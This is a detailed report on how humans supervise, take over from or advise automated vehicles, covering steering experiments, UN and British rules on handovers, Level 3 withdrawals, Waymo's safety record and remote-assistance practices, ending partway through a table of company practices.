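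George and colleagues recorded steering and vehicle movements, and after each drive asked participants to rate statements about control, responsibility and trust from 1 to 10. The team had predicted eight differences between the modes and found four. With shared control, people reacted sooner, needed less maximum force, intervened more often and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. The team found no evidence of the other four, which concerned how much the driver and automation steered against each other, how often drivers reversed their steering, how smooth the ride was, and how far the car strayed from its programmed path.

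The reaction time result is hard to interpret, though it looks the most impressive, because the two modes defined a reaction differently. In the traded mode, a reaction began when the driver gained authority over the wheel, while in the shared mode it began when the driver's torque started to conflict with the automation's. A driver in the shared mode who was just holding the wheel straight might therefore register as reacting the moment the car pulled against their hands, before noticing anything. Intervention counts also used different definitions. Time to collision does not have this problem, and it favoured shared control only modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation.

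Participants also tended to rate shared control higher for control, cooperation, safety and trust, though George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Some disliked the abrupt changes of control in the traded mode, and some complained that the wheel pushed against what they wanted to do in both modes. The more the driver's and the car's torques conflicted, the less participants felt that the car understood them.

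Unexpectedly, people who reacted later to the failure reported feeling more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like taking charge than an early, small one. Whatever the explanation, the finding is a reason not to judge an override by how much control drivers say they have.

The experiment was small, and its researchers present it mainly as a demonstration of a method. Its conditions were also unusually favourable to supervision. The drives lasted under two minutes, each automated one contained a failure, and participants were warned that the car might cause a collision. An owner on a dull motorway, months after the car last made a mistake, is in a very different position. The study can only compare how drivers who are already alert handle two kinds of steering wheel, and for those drivers shared control looks somewhat better.

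### Meaningful human control

George and colleagues were testing "meaningful human control", the principle that people should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, the important decisions of automated systems. The idea began in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) applies it to road traffic, using two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018.

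The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. These can be immediate, such as a driver's wish to leave more room for a cyclist, or general, such as society's wish that cars not injure people. If a road crew closes a ramp to protect its workers and a car drives past the closure sign, the car has failed to track that reason, even if it is following its route perfectly.

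The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for what it does. Formally making someone responsible is not enough. Suppose a company makes a driver legally responsible for a car but never explains that the car can miss stationary lorries. The driver would know about the responsibility but not about this limit, so the company could not rely on that driver to meet the condition.

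By this standard, Tesla's practice is mixed. According to its Dutch manual, new users must watch a tutorial and pass a short quiz, which should help. But in the American manual, Tesla warns drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue through an intersection, and says that its behaviour "may appear inconsistent". This is sensible safety advice, but in giving it Tesla also admits that the person responsible for the car can't reliably predict what it will do next.

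Researchers on meaningful human control therefore only partly support the supervising-driver view. Calvert and colleagues explain that the two conditions do not require any particular person to have their hands on the controls. A designer or an employee in a control centre could satisfy the tracing condition, and a car could in principle track human reasons with nobody in the driver's seat. Even a driver with a working brake pedal may lack meaningful control. Calvert and colleagues argue that this has already happened in crashes where the law and the manufacturer expected the driver to act in an emergency but the driver realistically could not.

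### Whether the driver becomes a "moral crumple zone"

A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people can play a similar role for machines. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened, gets the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

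This applies to a Level 2 car, where the software can drive well for months while the driver's attention drifts. If the software then makes one bad error, the driver is responsible, because the driver is always responsible. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, complains that drivers remain "100% legally responsible" while the rules require them to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then "intervene in a split second".

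In the Delft experiment, participants felt highly responsible in both modes. George and colleagues observe that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limitations may have left them less able to do the job. So a driver's willingness to take responsibility is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair.

Defenders can reply that the manufacturer shares the burden with the driver. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to keep the system's actions controllable, even during a failure, allowing for the driver's reaction time. They must document any limit the system cannot detect and justify to the approval authority why this does not make it unsafe. They also may not mislead customers about what the system can do. Defenders can therefore argue that if a car gives its driver no realistic chance to correct an error, the manufacturer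 has broken the rules, and the remedy is to enforce them.

This reply is good as far as it goes, but what counts as "controllable" can still leave the driver very little time. In ordinary lane-keeping, the regulation limits sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it began to steer the wrong way at those limits, it would reach the lane marking in about one second. A driver holding the wheel would feel the turn begin and might well stop it, but one with their hands in their lap would have a much harder time.

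The controllability rule also suits a sudden swerve better than a failure to act. When a car drives steadily towards a closed lane, the driver can easily overpower the steering. It is harder to notice in time that the car should be doing something else, and light steering doesn't help the driver notice.

Another reply is that the problem remains even without a driver. The remote assistant who wrongly told the Waymo car in Austin that the school bus had no active signals is also a fairly obvious candidate for blame, and had much less information than someone in the front seat would have had. George and colleagues more constructively propose matching responsibility to the control that people really have. A driver who ignored six warnings while watching a film would then bear much of the blame for a crash, and one who had only a second to react would bear little. This seems right, but it amends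 the simple rule that the driver is responsible for everything.

The rules are making the objection harder to answer, because they increasingly let the car choose manoeuvres for which the driver remains responsible. In June 2026 the UN committee responsible for Regulation 171 adopted a new series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). ETSC says the amendments let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere.

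GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that Norway, at a January meeting, welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that the hands-off provisions brought driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the meeting said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome, but neither answered China's question.

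National regulators have kept approving Tesla's system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. On 20 November, Italy became the twelfth EU country to approve it, and its transport ministry told drivers to keep both hands on the wheel at all times (unwire.hk, *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批*, 2026). Tesla's Dutch manual, by contrast, describes a hands-free mode in which the driver's hands need only be empty and ready. An EU-wide vote on the system is planned for December.

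## The view that the vehicle should drive and call on the driver with warning

Supporters of the second view would free the driver from constantly supervising the car. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may do something else until the car alerts them to take over.

### Why a warning might work better than constant watching

The argument starts from what people can reasonably do. SAE International's standard separates monitoring from "receptivity", using the example of a telephone. A person can notice a phone ringing without having listened for it all afternoon. A fallback user only has to be receptive in this sense. Under the standard, the user is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror on an open highway and the car drives on unaffected.

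Supporters add that the car can predict many of its limits well in advance. A system that works only on motorways can use its map to give notice when the driver's exit is still three kilometres away. It can also use the same signals and allow the same minimum time to take over on every trip, so drivers can learn what to expect, whereas they can't learn when a Level 2 car will make its next mistake.

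Another argument for this view is that when the car does the driving, it is fair to hold its maker responsible for the driving and the person responsible only for what they do after a proper warning. This addresses much of the "moral crumple zone" complaint about Level 2.

The UN's rules for motorway Level 3 systems reflect this view, at least for the roads they cover. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission also held it, and their 2022 joint report proposed the legal role that Britain has since adopted for the person in the driver's seat. Among carmakers, Mercedes-Benz and BMW went furthest in supporting it. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* promoted the feature as improving both comfort and safety.

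The weakest of these claims is that the limits can be known in advance. Urgent Communications' *Vehicle-human handover at Level 3 still an unsolved challenge* summarises a paper by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, that lists situations in which a car may need a driver within seconds. Low sun or worn lane markings can prevent the cameras from locating the car. A car in front can change lanes and reveal an obstacle. The end of a motorway might account for most takeover requests on an ordinary trip, but a slow response is most dangerous in the cases Cummings lists.

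### One handover from request to stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the handover in more detail than any other rule in this field. It covers "automated lane keeping systems" on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited the systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows 130 km/h, but a car that goes above 60 must be able to change lanes while bringing itself to a stop. (The timings below come from that version. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists further supplements that regulators considered in 2025.)

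Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h while its driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. The car detects that it is nearing a limit, such as the driver's exit, heavy rain or a failed sensor. It must issue a takeover request (called a transition demand in the regulation) with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the film must stop at the same moment. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it may not stop in the road unless the situation requires it.

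If the driver does nothing, the warning must become stronger and include vibration within four seconds. To take over, the driver must put a hand on the wheel, and the car must check that the driver is paying attention. It can count the driver as attentive if their eyes are mainly on the road ahead, their eyes are on the mirrors, or their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. Grabbing the wheel while still looking at a screen is not enough to end the automated driving, although steering firmly or pressing a pedal with a hand on the wheel can end it.

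When the system switches off, it must not switch to a lesser form of continuous driver assistance. The driver takes back the whole driving task, though emergency braking stays on and the car may gradually reduce its steering support.

If nobody responds, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes, or its own lane if it can't. It may move again only after manual input, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

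The table shows how far a car travels if it holds its speed for the first ten seconds and then brakes at that limit.

| Point in the handover | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Latest moment for the stronger warning (4 seconds) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre (10 seconds) | 167 m | 361 m |
| Standstill (about 14 seconds at 60 km/h, 19 at 130) | 201 m | 524 m |

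The ten seconds come with an exception. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

The car must also check that the driver is able to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must ask them to take over. It must also look for signs that the driver is awake and available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. At least two kinds of sign must have confirmed this within the past 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over.

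A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could therefore sleep for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request and another 10 before the car begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers almost two kilometres. Under this view that is acceptable because the car is supposed to be driving competently throughout, though it would be alarming in a Level 2 car.

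### How a wrong map changes the request

Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, which the car knows about in advance, from unplanned ones. For a planned event, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the request must come at least the 524 metres in the table before the event, unless the car slows down while it waits. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the request "upon detection", however close the event is.

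The ten-second rule sets how long the car must wait for the driver to respond to a request to take over. It doesn't guarantee the driver ten seconds of warning before a hazard. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a blocked lane 150 metres ahead, which it will reach in about four seconds. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, above which the regulation counts braking as an emergency manoeuvre, takes 130 metres, so the car must start within about half a second. A request to the driver would make little difference in that time, so the car has to deal with the hazard itself. The regulation requires it to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates.

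The regulation gives road construction as an example of an unplanned event. But if the map already shows the roadworks, the car can plan for them as it would for an exit. BMW Group advertised such a map for its Level 3 car. According to another version of its announcement, the live map was "always up to the minute".

If the map is missing the roadworks, the same closure becomes an unplanned event, and the driver loses most of the notice. If the sensors then fail to recognise the cones, the car issues no request to take over. The regulation requires that the car "shall recognise all situations" in which it needs to hand back control, but a car that fails to recognise a closure cannot detect that it has broken this rule.

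A map can also hide a problem that would otherwise have triggered a request. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 car uses a digital map or follows the car in front to get through a short stretch of faded lane markings. It calls on the driver only if the markings disappear for longer. This is sensible if the map is right. But if a road crew has removed the old markings because the lanes have moved, the map could cause the car to treat the wrong path as reliable and delay the request when the driver would be most useful.

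The opposite mistake, an unnecessary request to take over, is less dangerous. A map that still shows last week's roadworks may trigger one, and a driver watching a film would miss a few minutes of it. But if this happens often enough, drivers may start to treat requests as a nuisance.

### Overriding a car that has not asked

If a fallback user looks up, sees a closure sign and acts without a request, the result depends on the control they use.

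A driver can override the car's steering by turning the wheel with enough force for long enough. The threshold has to vary with signs of the driver's attention, presumably so that a driver watching the road can take over more easily than one who knocks the wheel while reaching for a bag. Braking harder than the car also overrides the system, but if the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the system stays on and issues a takeover request. Using the turn signal also triggers a request. A driver can also switch the system off with a dedicated control, which has to guard against accidental presses. When the driver uses it, the car has to make sure that they are steering.

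The regulation's introduction describes the driver as free to override the system "at any time", but its detailed rules limit this freedom. If the car detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching the system off until the danger has passed.

Unlike the Level 2 rules, these rules do not always let the driver override the car. That makes sense if a Level 3 user has just looked up from a film and swerves towards a lorry that the car has detected but they have not noticed. It is harder to defend if the car has made the mistake. For instance, it might stop a driver from steering out of a closed lane because it has wrongly detected a vehicle in the next one.

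### The user-in-charge in British law

Britain has developed the legal side of this view most fully. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in a position to control an authorised vehicle that is driving itself is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives.

According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, users-in-charge must still be awake, sober and in the driving seat, hold the right licence, and be able to take over within the time allowed. They do not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone.

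The person's immunity mostly ends when the car has issued a proper request and the time allowed for a response has run out. After that, they are responsible for how the car drives, even if they never touched the wheel. But the car must deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond, and if its failure to do so results in an offence, the person keeps the immunity. Separate exceptions to the immunity cover unpaid tolls, a car the person leaves badly parked, and tampering that makes the system work where it isn't authorised.

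The Act is fairly clear about a closed motorway lane. If the car drives past the sign without issuing a request, the user-in-charge has done nothing wrong. If the car detects its mistake late and hands back control among the cones, they are still protected from the consequences of what the car did, unless their own driving after the handover falls below that of a careful and competent driver. This is close to matching responsibility to real control, as proposed, which the simple Level 2 rule doesn't do.

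An accused person who claims the immunity carries part of the burden of proof. They must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in the ordinary case, that the response time had not run out. In practice, proving this will depend on the car's records of when it issued the request and when the person took over.

Responsibility for the driving passes to the company accountable for the vehicle, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. Victims do not have to wait for a decision on who was responsible, because insurers have had primary civil liability since an earlier Act took effect in 2021, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The Department for Transport notes that insurers can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

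Much of this is not yet in effect. The sections on the user-in-charge did not come into force when the Act passed, and the government still has to write the detailed regulations. Its call for evidence ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. The government asked whether the law should set a minimum response time, what that minimum should be, and whether users-in-charge need training. Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the government's target for getting self-driving vehicles safely onto the roads.

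### The 2026 UN rules for fallback users

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It applies to everything from motorway features to city driving, and requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The forum also adopted a similar global technical regulation, meant for countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicle types in the European way. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the American delegate said in January that the US would put the draft out for public comment.

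Both texts provide for a fallback user, but they treat that role differently than Regulation 157 does. They rely more on the maker's safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and on monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Japan's delegate described them this way in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

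The clearest result is that the draft the Department for Transport described in December 2025 had no minimum warning time. The maker decides how long the driver gets and has to justify the figure in its safety case. Other provisions are closer to the older rules. One, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. An annex calls for the car to fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", a phrase that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in the May 2026 amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft UK guidance would also let some systems hand control to the fallback user when a police officer gives instructions.

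If makers set the warning time, those with good evidence could choose a better figure for each situation. Ten seconds may be more than enough in a slow jam but too short at 130 km/h for a driver who was reading. But leaving the choice to makers weakens one of the main arguments for Level 3, that a fixed warning makes the transfer predictable. A driver who changes cars might get fifteen seconds in one and eight in another, with different sounds. The British government seems to have seen this difficulty, since it also asked whether requests should follow common standards across makes and models.

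The new regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in roughly a month. But the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. More than a fifth of those countries would have to object to block it. The drafting group's work list on GlobalAutoRegs also leaves some handover questions for later, including how a system should switch off and how it should pass control to a driver assistance system.

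### Requests that adapt to the driver

A fixed warning is the same for a driver who is glancing at a text and one who is half asleep. A car with cabin cameras could do better, and one that can also hold a conversation might do better still. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) examines how far existing research supports this.

Feng's main example is a car that approaches unfamiliar roadworks and prompts the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that the driver has understood the scene, or only that they followed the prompt. The answer may express confidence in the car rather than any ability to drive it. Looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car are different things, and drivers regain them at different speeds.

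The car's question also changes what the car is trying to measure. If it asks which lane is open, the driver will look at the lanes, and a gaze tracker will classify the driver as attentive. A model trained on drivers who looked up unprompted may then overestimate this driver's readiness. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the study did not establish whether they took over any better.

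Questions also take time. At 130 km/h, a car travels 144 metres during a four-second exchange, which takes up 40% of a ten-second warning. Feng's rule is that the car should ask a question only if doing so improves the driving decision enough to justify the attention and time it takes. Planned events leave time for questions, since a car could start preparing the driver a minute before an exit. For an obstacle that has just appeared, a loud noise is probably better than a conversation.

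Feng wants randomised comparisons in simulators, with separate tests on new drivers and on new ways of prompting them, and close attention to cases where the car wrongly judges the driver ready. Until those studies are done, it seems safest to let the car lengthen the warning time to suit the driver, but not shorten it because the driver looks alert.

### Inagaki and Sheridan's objection to the definition

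A different criticism is that the standard definition of Level 3 left out the most important case, in which the driver fails to react to the request to take over. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who specialize in how people work with automation, raised it in 2018 against the 2016 edition of the SAE standard. Their question is summarized in lecture slides from the University of Tsukuba.

On their reading of that edition, the car asks the driver to take over within a certain time and then switches itself off. Inagaki and Sheridan compared this with a car that keeps control until it has confirmed that the driver is driving. Let *r* be the probability that the driver responds in time, *a* the benefit of a successful takeover, *b* the benefit of the car bringing itself to a safe stop, and *c* the cost of a moving car that nobody controls. The expected values are

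switching off regardless: *r* × *a* − (1 − *r*) × *c*

keeping control until the driver takes over: *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

The second design scores higher than the first by (1 − *r*) × (*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever the driver might not respond. With invented values of *r* = 0.98, *a* = 1, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 20, the first design scores 0.58 and the second 0.99.

They also considered letting the driver refuse the request. The car would stop safely if the driver refused, but the automation would still switch off if the driver didn't respond. This option ranks between the two because some drivers who feel unable to take over will say so. Announcing the handover and switching off almost at once ranks last.

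The best design fell between Levels 3 and 4 as then defined. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either adding a level between them, which a 2014 edition of the definitions had in effect included, or rewriting Level 3 so that the car deals with a driver who does not respond.

The value of *r* may differ between the two designs, because drivers who know that the car will stop by itself may be slower to put the film away. The safer design still scores higher even if this effect is fairly large. In the example, it would score 0.96 if *r* fell to 0.90.

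Regulators and SAE International have largely accepted that the car should have a fallback if the driver does not respond. Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving until the driver takes over or the car has stopped, and British law will require something similar. SAE's announcement of the 2021 edition of its standard listed "the possibility of some automated fallback at SAE Level 3" among the clarifications. But the standard still allows a Level 3 car that cannot stop itself, so a buyer can learn more from the approval rules than from the Level 3 label.

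Rewriting the SAE levels again might not help much. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) review the criticisms of the scheme, including Inagaki and Sheridan's, and conclude that a clearly better one is hard to devise. Germany's highway research institute uses plainer language for the public and calls this arrangement "automated mode", in which the vehicle is fully responsible until it asks the driver to resume. Such plain language seems necessary, since Kim and colleagues cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

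In a part of their critique that is harder to answer with a rule, Inagaki and Sheridan asked whether the car should brake gently while it waits, to give the driver more time. They found that this helps if drivers handle the emergency better than the car would (*a* greater than *b*), but can do harm if they handle it worse, because it encourages more of them to take over. Their example of a bad takeover was Air France Flight 447, whose trained pilots lost control over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

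### Why the cars have gone from the showrooms

BMW introduced its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, in March 2024 as a €6,000 option on the 7 Series. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. BMW dropped it from the updated 7 Series due in late April 2026, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

Mercedes-Benz had started earlier, with Drive Pilot on the S-Class and EQS in 2022, and later raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. In late 2023 it became the first company to offer Level 3 in the United States. It withdrew the system there in January 2026, at least for the time being, leaving America without an eyes-off system in private cars, as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (2026). Stellantis had shelved its own programme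 in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Private buyers in Germany and the United States therefore apparently have no new Level 3 car they can buy in late 2026, and both German makers are concentrating on more capable driver assistance.

Neither company blamed unsafe handovers, so the withdrawals are weak evidence of whether drivers can manage them. They do show that the arrangement is hard to sell when it works only in narrow conditions. S&P Global reports that BMW's customers were disappointed by, among other things, the system's limited usefulness and regular deactivation. A system that works only below 60 km/h has to call the driver back whenever the jam clears, so customers who had paid to stop driving repeatedly had to take over. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved".

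A higher top speed would reduce interruptions, but the car would travel farther during each warning. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, about the 130 km/h limit in Regulation 157. The company is also testing a driverless S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

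## The view that the vehicle should need no driver and people should only advise it

A supervising driver or a fallback user is in the car to take over when its software can't handle a situation. Supporters of this view think people do this job badly. They would allow a driverless vehicle on public roads only if it can handle every failure itself. Remote advisers may help it interpret an unusual scene, but it must stay safe even if they don't answer.

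Waymo and most of its American competitors hold this view. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck should be no less safe if a remote specialist fails to respond to it for any reason (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

### Why Google gave up on standby drivers

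Waymo began as a project inside Google, which did not originally plan to remove the driver. In autumn 2012 it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers merged by hand, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was recording them.

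Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that over the following weeks the volunteers found their commutes less tiring, and one said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. It also describes a man who turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Others napped or put on make-up, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017). The company stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over in dangerous situations.

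The story is telling, but it is limited as an experiment. Waymo's account omits how many volunteers were distracted and for how long, and by 2015 the company had a commercial reason to tell it. The volunteers were also supposed to watch the road throughout, so their behaviour is stronger evidence against constant supervision than against a car that gives its driver ten seconds' notice. On warnings, Waymo relied on other people's research, including a US government study in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control.

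Besides its concern about drivers' attention, Waymo wanted a car that needs no licensed driver so that people who can't drive could use it.

A simple formula makes the safety argument more exact. Let *f* be the number of crashes per million miles that the vehicle would have with nobody to intervene, *c* the share of those that a standby driver prevents, and *g* the number per million miles that the driver causes by intervening wrongly. With a standby driver, the crash rate is

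*f* × (1 − *c*) + *g*

so the driver improves safety only if *f* × *c* is greater than *g*. Suppose that early software has *f* = 10 and that the driver catches half of its errors but causes 0.2 crashes. The driver then cuts the rate from 10 to 5.2. Now suppose that better software has *f* = 0.5. The driver, who hasn't seen an error for months, catches only a fifth of them and still causes 0.2 crashes. The rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the car would be safer without its driver.

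The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If drivers rarely intervene wrongly, even an inattentive driver is worth having. Supporters of driverless cars therefore need evidence that *f* is already very low.

### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer causing any injury, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

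The 95% figure represents 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies the vehicles had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Luck can't explain a gap this large, even with a count as small as three. A standard 95% interval around that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and 8.8 crashes would still be about 85% below the human figure.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of the 88, another driver may have hit the back of its car.

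The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo counts their crashes from police reports and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the figure for serious crashes, which if anything understates Waymo's advantage.

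The human drivers in this comparison include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat, but Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles accounts for the newer car, though not for the driver's sobriety or attention. Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of drivers overall and 90% below those of people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

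Waymo's crash comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cities where it operates get little snow. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. Analysts have pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

The comparison excludes freeways, which is its most important omission for work zones. It therefore leaves out the incidents that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways. Those incidents would not count even if Waymo added freeways, because driving past road workers without hitting anything is not a crash. Raw totals can misleadingly suggest that the cars are becoming less safe. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate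 per mile fell.

The record also comes from cars with remote assistance, which Waymo credits with helping it expand safely. It compares those cars with people driving ordinary cars, whereas the formula above requires a comparison with people supervising a Waymo. The record is strong evidence that a driverless service can be much safer than ordinary driving on city streets, but we can't tell from it whether an attentive person in the front seat would have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

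### One request, from the car's question to the answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car may send a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said the software also sends requests when it could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard.

Waymo's system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of task. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more senior event response team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing.

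The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps if a lorry has just blocked the view of a sign. The agent may then answer the car's question, mark a lane as closed, or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the agent proposes a path.

While it waits for the agent's answer, the car remains in control and keeps reassessing the scene. It usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers, perhaps because it has moved closer and can detect more of the cones. Otherwise, the agent answers in what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds", including the time needed to look and think. Waymo gives no more precise figure.

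The car then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. In one case Waymo describes, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it merge again, and it did. If the car finds no safe way to continue, it stays where it is, and a roadside crew may have to drive it away. The agent returns to the pool after each answer and may next help a car in another city.

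This final check catches some mistakes better than others. The sensors can detect a cyclist in the path even if the agent believes it is clear. But a car that has asked which lane is closed may have little evidence to correct a wrong answer, and in the Austin school bus case the check did not prevent the error. Aurora's principle protects a truck when nobody answers, but it does not address wrong answers. One remedy might be to require a second agent to agree whenever a mistaken "yes" could endanger a pedestrian.

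The definition of remote assistance also presents a difficulty. SAE International's standard describes it as help for a system that meets a situation it "cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that such a situation could itself create an unreasonable risk. The advice-only view requires that this never happen. The car may be unable to continue its trip, but it must be able to keep everyone safe while it waits.

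### What remote staff can do at seven companies

People use "remote operation" for tasks ranging from answering a question to steering. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle's software processes what the remote person sends. They also describe remote intervention, which fits neither label well. In remote intervention, a person can order a safe stop, release a waiting vehicle or switch off its driving system, but does not steer.

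Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 to ask what their remote staff do. The table combines the companies' replies with delay figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his staff compiled partly from later correspondence.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control | One-way network delay | Location of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, request a lane, propose a path | No remote driving; an unused tool can prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
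| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it a short distance | Yes, as a last resort, from 2 mph or less and up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another; sometimes direct it to move or stop | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Michigan |
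| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 ms | US |
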